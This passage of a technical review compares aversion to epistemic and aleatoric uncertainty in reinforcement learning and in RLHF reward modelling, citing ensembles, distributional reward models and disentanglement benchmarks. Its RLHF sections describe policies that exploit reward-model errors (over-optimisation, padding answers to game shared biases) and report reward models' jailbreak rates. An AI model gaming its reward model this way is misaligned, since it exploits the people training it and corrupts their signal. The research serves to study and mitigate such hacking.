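where m and σ refer to the next state and action, γ discounts later rewards, and β sets the amount of pessimism. (The full target also has a term that encourages varied actions.) The actor maximises m − βσ too. The standard deviation covers the randomness of only one step, but every target contains a penalty, so the caution builds up over an episode.

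Özalp calls this uncertainty aleatoric, using the term more broadly than this report does. Özalp's usage includes variation caused by changes in the policy during training, which occurs even if nothing in the environment is random.

The closest comparison is with ESTAC, which replaces the penalty on σ with the lower of two critics' estimates, as in SAC-N with N = 2. STAC had the higher average return on eight of nine standard tasks. This is weaker evidence for basing pessimism on noise than it appears, because Özalp chose the best-scoring β and use of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) for STAC separately on each task, while ESTAC had no dropout. With dropout in both of its networks and the same β on every task, STAC would have beaten ESTAC on at most five tasks.

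Only three of the nine tasks have a random environment. In one of them, LunarLander with wind and turbulence, STAC's winning score of 265.7 equals its score at β = 0, so pessimism apparently did not contribute to the win. As β rose to 0.5, the score fell to −77.7. Less pessimism also worked better on the harder of two walking tasks with random terrain, while the easier one needed more. These scores are average returns, so they show the average effect of caution but not whether it prevented the worst episodes.

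Özalp tested for a change in behaviour in a version of Risky PointMass with a milder hazard. The chance of a penalty is highest at the centre of the circle, where the agent loses 1 point per step on average instead of 5, and the agent sometimes slips. Özalp chose these rewards so that a risk-neutral agent should go straight through, which avoids the flaw in the earlier version. The agent crossed the circle at low β and increasingly went round it at higher β. This is the expected effect of aversion to noise, but the evidence is a set of heat maps from one training run per setting, and the test did not include ESTAC.

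An offline agent with enough data about the circle would probably learn the detour too, since CODAC's agent learned a similar one. Özalp's case for doing without epistemic caution would not carry over, because it is that a learner should visit unfamiliar states and actions to explore them. An offline learner can't explore, and both ORAAC and CODAC performed far worse without their epistemic caution.

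## Language-model training with uncertain rewards

A language model trained on human feedback has much the same problem as an offline learner. Its reward comes from a fixed set of human judgements, and training pushes it towards answers that those judgements don't cover.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r. The standard assumption, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) sets out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

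P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of 2 points therefore means people choose A 88% of the time. The reward model learns the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The language model, which is now the policy, writes answers for the reward model to score. In GRPO, a common training method, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others. A penalty keeps the policy close to the original language model.

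In 2023, Gao and colleagues used a stronger "gold" reward model as a substitute for human judgement and found that its scores diverged from the ordinary reward model's as training went on. This is over-optimisation, in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that the environment in this training is deterministic, because each word the model writes is added to the text, so the uncertainty that matters is about the reward.

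### Disagreement among models and among people

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can score an unfamiliar answer differently. This uncertainty is epistemic, since more comparisons of the right kind would bring the scores together. People also disagree about answers, and asking more people does not remove the disagreement. This is closer to aleatoric uncertainty, because the value of an answer depends on who reads it. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) makes this distinction.

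In a made-up example, two reward models predict how readers would rate three answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | everyone gives 9 | everyone gives 1 | 5 |
| Divisive | half give 8, half give 1 | half give 8, half give 1 | 4.5 |
| Bland | everyone gives 4 | everyone gives 4 | 4 |

When risk is measured by the worst case, a policy averse to epistemic uncertainty gives the divisive answer, and one averse to both kinds of uncertainty gives the bland answer. A policy averse only to aleatoric uncertainty gives the unfamiliar answer, because neither reward model predicts that readers will disagree about it. A risk-neutral policy also gives the unfamiliar answer.

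Not everyone accepts this mapping. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a single true score, and only a person's choice between two answers is random. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore treats uncertainty about the score as purely epistemic. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead uses an ensemble whose members represent different people's preferences, so disagreement among them need not reflect ignorance.

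Some disagreement among people is also just bad data. Ivey (2025), in *NUTMEG*, uses annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while keeping systematic disagreements. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows how to measure the lasting part by asking the same person twice. Record each choice as +1 or −1, let μ be the average over everyone, and let τ be the variance between people's personal averages. Then

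two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²) / 2

one person gives two different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

and the gap between these rates is τ/2. If half of the annotators always prefer A and half always prefer B, two people disagree half the time but nobody contradicts themselves. If everyone picks at random, both rates are 50%. Data with one label per person look the same in both cases, yet only in the first are there readers with a stable dislike for a cautious policy to respect.

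### Penalising disagreement among reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) trains several reward models and combines their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The mean gives a risk-neutral policy, and the other two give policies averse to epistemic uncertainty. Since all three rules can use the same ensemble, comparing them isolates the effect of epistemic aversion fairly well.

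Averaging the scores of several reward models offers limited protection because one faulty model can raise the mean. If five models score a bad answer 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, its mean is 2, which is higher than the mean of a sound answer that they all score 1. Using the lowest score avoids this problem because the bad answer gets 0 and the sound one gets 1.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model as the true reward. When the system picked the best of many sampled answers, the two cautious rules almost eliminated over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

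Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules approximate or are limits of one formula,

r̃ = −β · log E[exp(−r / β)]

where the average runs over the possible rewards for an answer, and a smaller β means more caution. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 3 and two score it at −1. The mean is 2.2 and the lowest score is −1. The formula gives about 0.5 at β = 1 and −0.6 at β = 0.25. The variance penalty that corresponds to β = 0.25 gives −3.5, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, although with five models the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%.

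The formula is purely theoretical and does not depend on the source of the spread. It produces aversion to epistemic uncertainty when applied to an ensemble's scores, and to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty when applied to a distribution that also includes disagreement between people.

An ensemble can't protect against errors that all its members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles whose members had different random seeds from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better, and both kinds did better than single reward models. But some reward hacking survived in every ensemble, because all the members made similar mistakes.

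*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits each reward model's error into a part shared by all the models and a part specific to that model. Disagreement among the models reflects only the specific part. If five reward models all overrate long answers by 3 points, they agree, so a penalty for disagreement is zero and the policy learns to pad its answers. If their errors are instead +4, +2, 0, −2 and −4, the mean score is correct, but the penalty still lowers it. Detecting the shared error requires an outside check, such as new human ratings, or extra assumptions about the errors.

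### Caution about divided opinion

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. It trains the reward model on comparisons in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the training data doesn't record which standard each annotator used. A helpful but harmful answer might score +4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. Its mean of 0.5 is higher than that of a refusal that scores 0 on both, but a cautious choice based on the lower tail favours the refusal.

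They tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful answer above the safe one. All the models in the table learned from the combined data.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
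| Mean and variance, risk-neutral | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories of score, risk-neutral | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories of score, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-neutral and risk-averse rows use the same learned distributions, so risk aversion alone explains the drop in jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%. The improvement over an ordinary reward model is smaller, from 25.1% to 13.4%, because the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when risk-neutral. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons had a jailbreak rate of 3.7%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

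The spread also appeared where the two standards were mixed. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than from hidden differences between annotators. For the mean-and-variance model, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The spread is aleatoric only for a model that has no information about which question the annotator was answering. As with the coin toss, a more detailed model would remove part of it.

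The experiment did not test aversion to epistemic uncertainty. Penalising disagreement within an ensemble of ordinary reward models trained on the same mixture might not help, because the models could all agree on a high average score for a harmful answer. The experiment also tested only how reward models rank ready-made answers, and did not train a policy on the cautious scores.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of caution to choosing from a fixed set of answers that a language model has written, without retraining the model. It uses essentially the same formula as Hahami and colleagues, but with people's ratings of an answer rather than an ensemble's scores. A variant first finds the candidates whose cautious scores are close to the best, then picks the one with the least disagreement.

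Two of the rival selection rules target the reward model's epistemic uncertainty instead. "Caution" penalises answers that look atypical, and "MC-Dropout" measures how much the score changes when parts of the network are switched off at random. Every rule chose from the same candidate answers. Zou and colleagues used different raters for selection and evaluation, so that no rule was judged by the ratings it had used. The table covers the 20% of prompts on which people disagreed most.

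| Selection rule | Mean human rating | Spread among raters | Mean over worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Caution | 7.81 | 0.85 | 6.94 |
| MC-Dropout | 7.88 | 0.84 | 7.25 |
| DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC, least disagreement | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

The least-disagreement variant had a larger advantage over the highest-average rule on prompts that divided people more. On the least controversial fifth of prompts, its mean rating was 0.13 points higher, and the two tied on 80 prompts out of 100. On the most controversial fifth, its mean rating was 1.04 points higher, with 51 wins and 4 losses.

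This is the closest language-model research has come to a side-by-side test of the two kinds of caution, but the kind of caution may not explain the difference in results. The rule that picks the highest average score had the lowest mean rating, whereas it would have had the highest by definition if the average scores had been accurate. As in BridgeMaze, caution probably helped partly by correcting poor estimates of the average, which are an epistemic problem.

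Zou and colleagues' theory justifies the same penalty in two ways. An answer that divides people will displease some of them however well we know its average rating, and that average is also harder to estimate from a few ratings. The penalty needed for estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, so 100 times as many raters would cut it tenfold, but people would still disagree about the answer. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of raters could therefore show which justification matters more.

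When many human ratings aren't available, DARC rewrites each answer in ways meant to preserve its style and measures how much the reward model's score changes. For individual answers, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for average score and length. But a score that changes with superficial rewording may also indicate a faulty reward model, so this version of DARC could be averse to both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

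### Estimating both in one system

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. Each reward model predicts a normal distribution for every attribute of an answer. The aleatoric score is the sum of the variances, and the epistemic score is the disagreement within an ensemble of these models.

*AERO* (2026) similarly separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, using entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of their individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. If two models both predict that 50% of people will prefer A, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one predicts 99% and the other 1%, the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.92 of it is epistemic. AERO uses these estimates to choose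 which comparisons to send for labelling, because a new label is more useful where the models' predictions differ than where they all predict that people will be divided.

Comparisons alone may not be enough to estimate the spread of opinion about each answer. Suppose scores are normally distributed and people prefer A to B 84% of the time. A's mean score could be 1 point higher than B's, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 0 for B, but the data would fit equally well if the standard deviations were swapped. A policy that subtracts two standard deviations from each answer's mean score would choose B in the first case and A in the second.

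*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that the problem is general and solves it by adding two yes-or-no labels for each answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and people say that the answer clears them 84% and 50% of the time, its reward must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Other kinds of data can also help. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) proves when the strength of each preference is enough to identify how noisy the choices are for each prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, when annotators have different preferences, rankings of three or more answers are needed to identify how those preferences are distributed.

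Several methods improve training by estimating uncertainty but reduce it to one number. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) recognises epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty better than earlier uncertain reward models in its own tests, and using its uncertainty score as a penalty reduced reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives rewards with wide error intervals less weight in GRPO. Neither result shows which kind of uncertainty needed to be penalised.

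*TUR-DPO* (2026) also merges its two estimates, but one of its tests is close to an ablation. The method trains the policy directly on comparisons between answers. For each answer, it prompts a model several times to draw a graph of the answer's claims and how they support one another. Variation between the graphs is the epistemic score, and a checker's uncertainty about whether each claim is correct is the aleatoric score. The two scores together determine each comparison's weight in training.

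With only one graph, there is no variation to measure, so the weight depends on the aleatoric score alone. Going from one graph to two raised the share of exactly correct answers from 61.7% to 62.3%. The gain is small, and a second graph may also improve the method's other measurements from the graphs. The test doesn't show whether the policy became more cautious. The checker's doubt also differs from disagreement among people.

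No published study appears to have trained the same language model twice, once with a penalty on disagreement among reward models and once with a penalty on disagreement among people. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) used the same jailbreak test on distributional preference learning and a Bayesian posterior over rewards, but this again compared reward models rather than trained policies. Singha ran the two penalties separately, but in a gridworld where simulated annotators were programmed to disagree about the trap.

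The components for such a study already exist. In an ensemble of distributional reward models, each member predicts a mean and a variance for the reward of each answer. Penalising the variance of the means would make the policy averse to epistemic uncertainty, and penalising the mean of the variances would make it averse to aleatoric uncertainty. Both arms would use the same data and networks. The prompts would need candidate answers that differ from one another in both kinds of uncertainty. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so a penalty that is equal for every answer in the group cancels out and has no effect on the policy.

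## Settings where the choice made no difference

As in GRPO, a penalty that lowers the value of all an agent's options equally leaves its policy unchanged. Agents with different kinds of caution can have the same policy for other reasons too. We can predict when this will happen from the formulas for the four agents, and several experiments that found no difference fit those predictions.

### When one kind of uncertainty is missing

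The derivation for Lavaland applies wherever nothing is random once the agent knows θ. In that case, ρ(Z | θ) equals E[Z | θ] under each hypothesis, so the aleatoric-averse agent acts like the risk-neutral one, and the jointly averse agent acts like the epistemic-averse one.

*SENTINEL*, by Eriksson and colleagues, tested an agent that is, in theory, averse only to aleatoric uncertainty. The agent drove on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other cars, and each episode ended with a crash or after 40 steps. The table covers 20 training runs per agent, with standard errors. All three agents used an ensemble of four networks.

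| Agent | Crashes | Average return | Worst 25% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 617 ± 100 | 26.6 ± 0.3 | 20.9 ± 1.3 |
| Aleatoric-averse | 646 ± 128 | 26.8 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.4 |
| Jointly averse | 341 ± 44 | 27.4 ± 0.1 | 24.2 ± 0.5 |

Aversion to aleatoric uncertainty alone made no detectable difference. The formula predicts this if most crashes came from epistemic uncertainty, which is plausible because the agents were still learning to drive, but the paper doesn't measure how random the traffic was. The agent averse to both crashed much less. However, it applies a second risk measure on top of the first, so it is also more cautious overall. The paper reports no results for an agent averse only to epistemic uncertainty, although the same software could have produced one.

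In the opposite case, the agent has plenty of the right data, so its posterior puts nearly all the probability on one hypothesis, θ*. The epistemic-averse score then becomes E[Z | θ*], the same as the risk-neutral agent's, and the jointly averse score becomes ρ(Z | θ*), the same as the aleatoric-averse agent's. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly separates dangers an agent can avoid completely once it has learned where they are from those that may still harm it by chance after it fully understands its environment.

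Eriksson and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first has a mean return of 0. The second draws its return from a distribution centred on +1 with an unknown probability ω, and otherwise from one centred on −1. At first every value of ω is equally likely, so both actions average 0. An agent that plans for the worst 25% of hypotheses considers only values of ω up to 0.25 and scores the second action at −0.75. If the agent later learns from data that ω is 0.9, it scores the second action at 0.8 and takes it, as the risk-neutral agent does. In the paper's version, the aleatoric-averse and jointly averse agents both reached optimal behaviour as their beliefs narrowed, and differed mainly while ω was very uncertain.

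In the gridworld in Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's 2019 paper, an agent that enters water loses 10 points and the episode ends. It loses 0.1 points for every other step until it reaches the goal. Over about 100 runs, the epistemic-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, with a minor difference in how often they fell into the water.

This is partly because the agents' uncertainty shrank as they observed more transitions. But the experimenters also added a second version of the grid, with the goal in another place, so that some uncertainty would always remain. If the water was equally harmful in both versions, the agents didn't need aversion to epistemic uncertainty to avoid it.

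Plentiful data could also explain the Currency Exchange result, where an agent averse only to noise did about as well as one averse to both kinds of uncertainty.

### When one action is best by every standard

Suppose action A returns at least as much as action B under every hypothesis and every random outcome. The average, the worst case and CVaR can't fall when an outcome improves, so A scores at least as high as B on all of them. If A scores strictly higher on each measure, all four agents choose it.

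Unlike CVaR, a variance penalty can reject an option that never does worse than the alternative. Suppose A pays 0 or 10 with equal probability and B always pays 0. A has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so an agent that subtracts 0.3 times the variance scores A at −2.5 and B at 0, and picks B. An experiment that measures caution by variance can therefore show a difference between agents where one that uses CVaR would show none.

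In CartPole, the same behaviour is best by all the standards. The agent earns 1 point for each step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200, so a policy that balances the pole reliably is best both on average and in the worst case.

Eriksson and colleagues ran four agents on this task, each with a different pair of risk measures for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One used CVaR for both, one used the Wang measure for both, and two combined CVaR with the standard deviation. The four performed comparably. All of them were averse to both kinds of uncertainty, so the experiment compared risk measures and did not test aversion to one kind against aversion to the other. But because the task has no trade-off, neither difference should show in the results.

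### When every action has been tried equally often

The two kinds of caution can also coincide when both uncertainties are present. If an agent has tried an action n times and the outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the uncertainty about the action's mean is σ/√n. When n is the same for every action, the epistemic score is the aleatoric score divided by the constant √n.

| Action | Mean return | Noise (σ) | Trials (n) | Uncertainty of the mean (σ/√n) |
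|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 25 | 1 |

A is riskier than B by both measures. An agent that subtracts the noise from the mean scores A at 2 and B at 5, so it takes B. An agent that subtracts the uncertainty of the mean scores A at 10 and B at 9, so it takes A. The agents choose differently only because their penalties differ in strength. If the second agent multiplies its penalty by 5, it also scores A at 2 and B at 5.

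The jointly averse agent's penalty is also proportional to the noise, since the total standard deviation, √(σ² + σ²/n), is 10.2 for A and 5.1 for B. An experimenter who tested each agent at only one strength of aversion could conclude that the three agents behave differently, but a sweep over strengths would show that they all choose from the same set of policies.

Unequal coverage can make the two agents choose differently. If the agent has tried A 400 times and B only 4 times, the uncertainty of the mean is now 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B. The epistemic-averse agent prefers A however strong its aversion, while a sufficiently aleatoric-averse agent still prefers B.

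An imbalance in the number of trials reverses the epistemic ranking only if n_A / n_B is greater than (σ_A / σ_B)², which is 4 in this example. At a ratio of exactly 4, such as 100 trials of A and 25 of B, both means have an uncertainty of 1.

The exact proportion holds for a single decision with a weak prior. Over many steps, an action's value also depends on what the agent knows about later states, so the two scores will rarely match perfectly, but they can be close enough that the choice between them is unimportant. For instance, when Depeweg and colleagues selected new training data on a problem where both uncertainties were high in the same places, the choice of score made little difference.

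### Whether the two uncertainties can be measured apart

Agents act on estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which may be nearly identical even if the true uncertainties differ. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* with image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on the smaller CIFAR-10. They used the entropy formula described for AERO to split the total uncertainty from twelve methods that produce a range of plausible predictions for each image.

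On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. A rank correlation of 1 means that both estimates put the images in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

To translate these figures into choices, suppose two agents choose between random pairs of options with equal average rewards. One avoids the option with the higher epistemic estimate, and the other avoids the option with the higher aleatoric estimate. If the estimates are jointly normal, the agents pick the same option about 79% of the time when the rank correlation between the estimates is 0.78, and about 96% of the time when it is 0.99. If the estimates were unrelated, the agents would agree 50% of the time.

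Some of the correlation between estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is real. ImageNet has fewer examples of the kinds of image that people find ambiguous, so a model's epistemic uncertainty is also higher on those images. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

They also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between two estimates, the entropy of an ordinary classifier's prediction and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance had the best score for detecting unfamiliar images, but they had tuned it on the same kind of corrupted image they used in the test, and its advantage vanished when the corruption became slightly worse.

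If estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning are as closely related as these, calling an agent's penalty "epistemic" is poor evidence that the agent avoided only epistemic uncertainty. Tests designed to separate the two, such as BridgeMaze, are less prone to this problem because the agent's route shows what it avoids.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation is the wrong test. If the true uncertainties rise and fall together in a dataset, accurate estimates must do so too, as in the equal-coverage example. Checking that each estimate tracks its own target isn't enough either, because an estimate of total uncertainty would track both.

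One proposed method is to change one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed. In one experiment, classifiers were trained on between 1% and 100% of the data; more data should lower the epistemic estimate and leave the aleatoric one unchanged. In another, between 0% and 100% of the labels were shuffled; more shuffling should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one unchanged.

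An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet passed half of this test. Its epistemic estimate responded to the amount of data and had a correlation of 0.015 with the added label noise. But its aleatoric estimate, which should not have depended on the amount of data, had a correlation of 0.947 with the uncertainty due to the amount of data. This suggests that a penalty on ensemble disagreement could fall mainly on epistemic uncertainty, while a penalty on predicted noise would also fall on epistemic uncertainty.

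On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate usually grew with the training set, so the models underestimated noise when data were scarce. An agent averse only to noise would therefore be least cautious where it had the least data. In the 2026 credal grid experiment, the agent with a single estimate similarly took the hazardous route before it had seen any crashes.

The result also depended on how the networks were trained. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned an ensemble on CIFAR-10 from a single network pretrained on ImageNet, each estimate had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the uncertainty it should have ignored. The same problem may arise in language-model research, where ensembles of reward models often start from the same pretrained network. The tests also compare averages over whole datasets, whereas an agent has to compare individual actions.

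Predicting returns is closer to regression than to classifying photographs. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built 312 regression tasks with real inputs and artificial outputs. Because they had generated the outputs, they could calculate the correct posterior and compare estimates from 17 methods with the true uncertainties.

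The true noise and the true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42, so even a perfect method would have produced correlated estimates. The correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, depending on the method. For an ordinary ensemble of neural networks it was 0.36, slightly below the true correlation. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, judged against the true correlation, the two estimates are less entangled than Mucsányi and colleagues had suggested.

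However, the estimates were only moderately accurate. Their rank correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The true epistemic uncertainty here includes the error in the model's prediction, which most methods did not capture. *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that such errors make methods overstate aleatoric uncertainty and understate epistemic uncertainty. An agent that penalises predicted noise may therefore be partly penalising its own model's errors.

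A low correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates doesn't prove that they are good, because a meaningless score would have a low correlation with everything. *HybridFlow* (2025) nevertheless presents low correlation as evidence of better separation. In one series of runs in *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), the correlation between the two scores was only about 0.2, but the epistemic score's correlation with the model's errors was below 0.03. Using different methods for the two estimates doesn't guarantee separation either. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) used different methods, and the rank correlation between the estimates still reached 0.91 in one model.

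How well an epistemic score performs also depends on the test. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared fourteen methods on data with repeated human labels and found that a score can do well on one standard task and poorly on another. Wizgall and colleagues found the same when they trained models on white wine and tested them on recognising red wine. Their most accurate methods did very well when the red wines were far from the training data, but were little better than chance when the researchers matched the two wines for distance. Ensembles did best in the matched test. An agent's epistemic score could likewise detect one kind of unfamiliar situation and miss another.

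### Imperfect scores can still change decisions

An agent's scores need to be right only for the options it is choosing between, so it doesn't have to separate the two uncertainties everywhere. The robot with three routes illustrates how much error is tolerable. The unfamiliar tile has a standard deviation of about 5.4, all of it epistemic, and the slippery tile has a standard deviation of 3, all of it aleatoric. Suppose the robot subtracts a multiple of its epistemic score from each mean, but that score wrongly includes half of the noise.

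With a clean score, the robot takes the slippery tile at any weight above 0.37. The leak raises that tile's score from 0 to 1.5, so the robot takes it only at weights between 0.52 and 0.67. At higher weights it takes the detour, as a jointly averse agent would. Even with the leak, the score keeps the robot off the unfamiliar tile, which an aleatoric-averse agent would choose, but the robot's behaviour becomes easier to mistake for joint aversion.

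There is also direct evidence that the scores aren't interchangeable. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses a model that first predicts human-readable concepts, then predicts a label from them. The researchers replaced some of the predicted concepts with the correct ones, starting with those that had either the highest epistemic or the highest aleatoric scores. The two scores picked out different concepts, and correcting them affected the model's predictions differently.

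In reinforcement learning, *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists four properties that the two estimates should have during training and testing. It uses theory and experiments to show that agents can satisfy them with suitable methods, including ensembles. The 2018 experiments by Depeweg and colleagues also support the view that the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. The best weights on their two scores differed between the industrial plant and the wind turbine. If the scores had been proportional, changing the weight on either one would have produced the same set of policies.

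### What a null result can show

An experiment may fail to find a difference only because it was too small. On the highway, the aleatoric-averse agent had 28 more crashes than the risk-neutral one, with a standard error of about 162 on that difference. The 95% interval runs from roughly 290 fewer crashes to 350 more. It includes the jointly averse agent's reduction of 276, so the experiment doesn't rule out that aleatoric aversion alone helps just as much.

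A second pair of agents in the same study shows how unstable such comparisons are. With a different learning algorithm, VDQN, aversion to noise reduced the crashes from 1,252 to 871, a difference of only about 1.6 standard errors. Reducing the standard error to 50 crashes in the first comparison would take about 210 runs of each agent instead of 20, and the Currency Exchange comparison had only five runs of each agent.

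Different policies can also get equal scores. In Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's gridworld, walking five extra steps to stay away from the water lowers the return by 0.5 points. A 5% chance of falling in lowers it by about the same amount on average. An agent that takes the long way round and one that risks the shore could therefore have nearly equal average returns despite their different attitudes to risk. The distribution of falls is more informative here than regret, and a record of the routes would be better still.

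A null result may also occur because the agent's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is at or near zero, so penalising it leaves the agent risk-neutral in practice. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found that some methods, including Flipout, produced zero epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites evidence that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks get larger.

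Training can also fail to produce the intended level of caution. In a second experiment, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis trained agents to decide when to take a financial option whose value changes at random. A parameter β controls their caution, where zero is risk-neutral and more negative values are more averse. The agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while those with −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like an ordinary risk-neutral agent, which is the reverse of what the formula predicts. The most likely cause is the training method, which the paper describes as having high variance and slow convergence.

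An experimenter can rule out several of these explanations by first running the same agents on a task where the formulas predict different choices, such as the three routes. If the agents choose differently from one another there over a range of aversion strengths, they are cautious in the intended ways, and a null result on another task is better evidence about that task. None of the studies with null results reports such a check.
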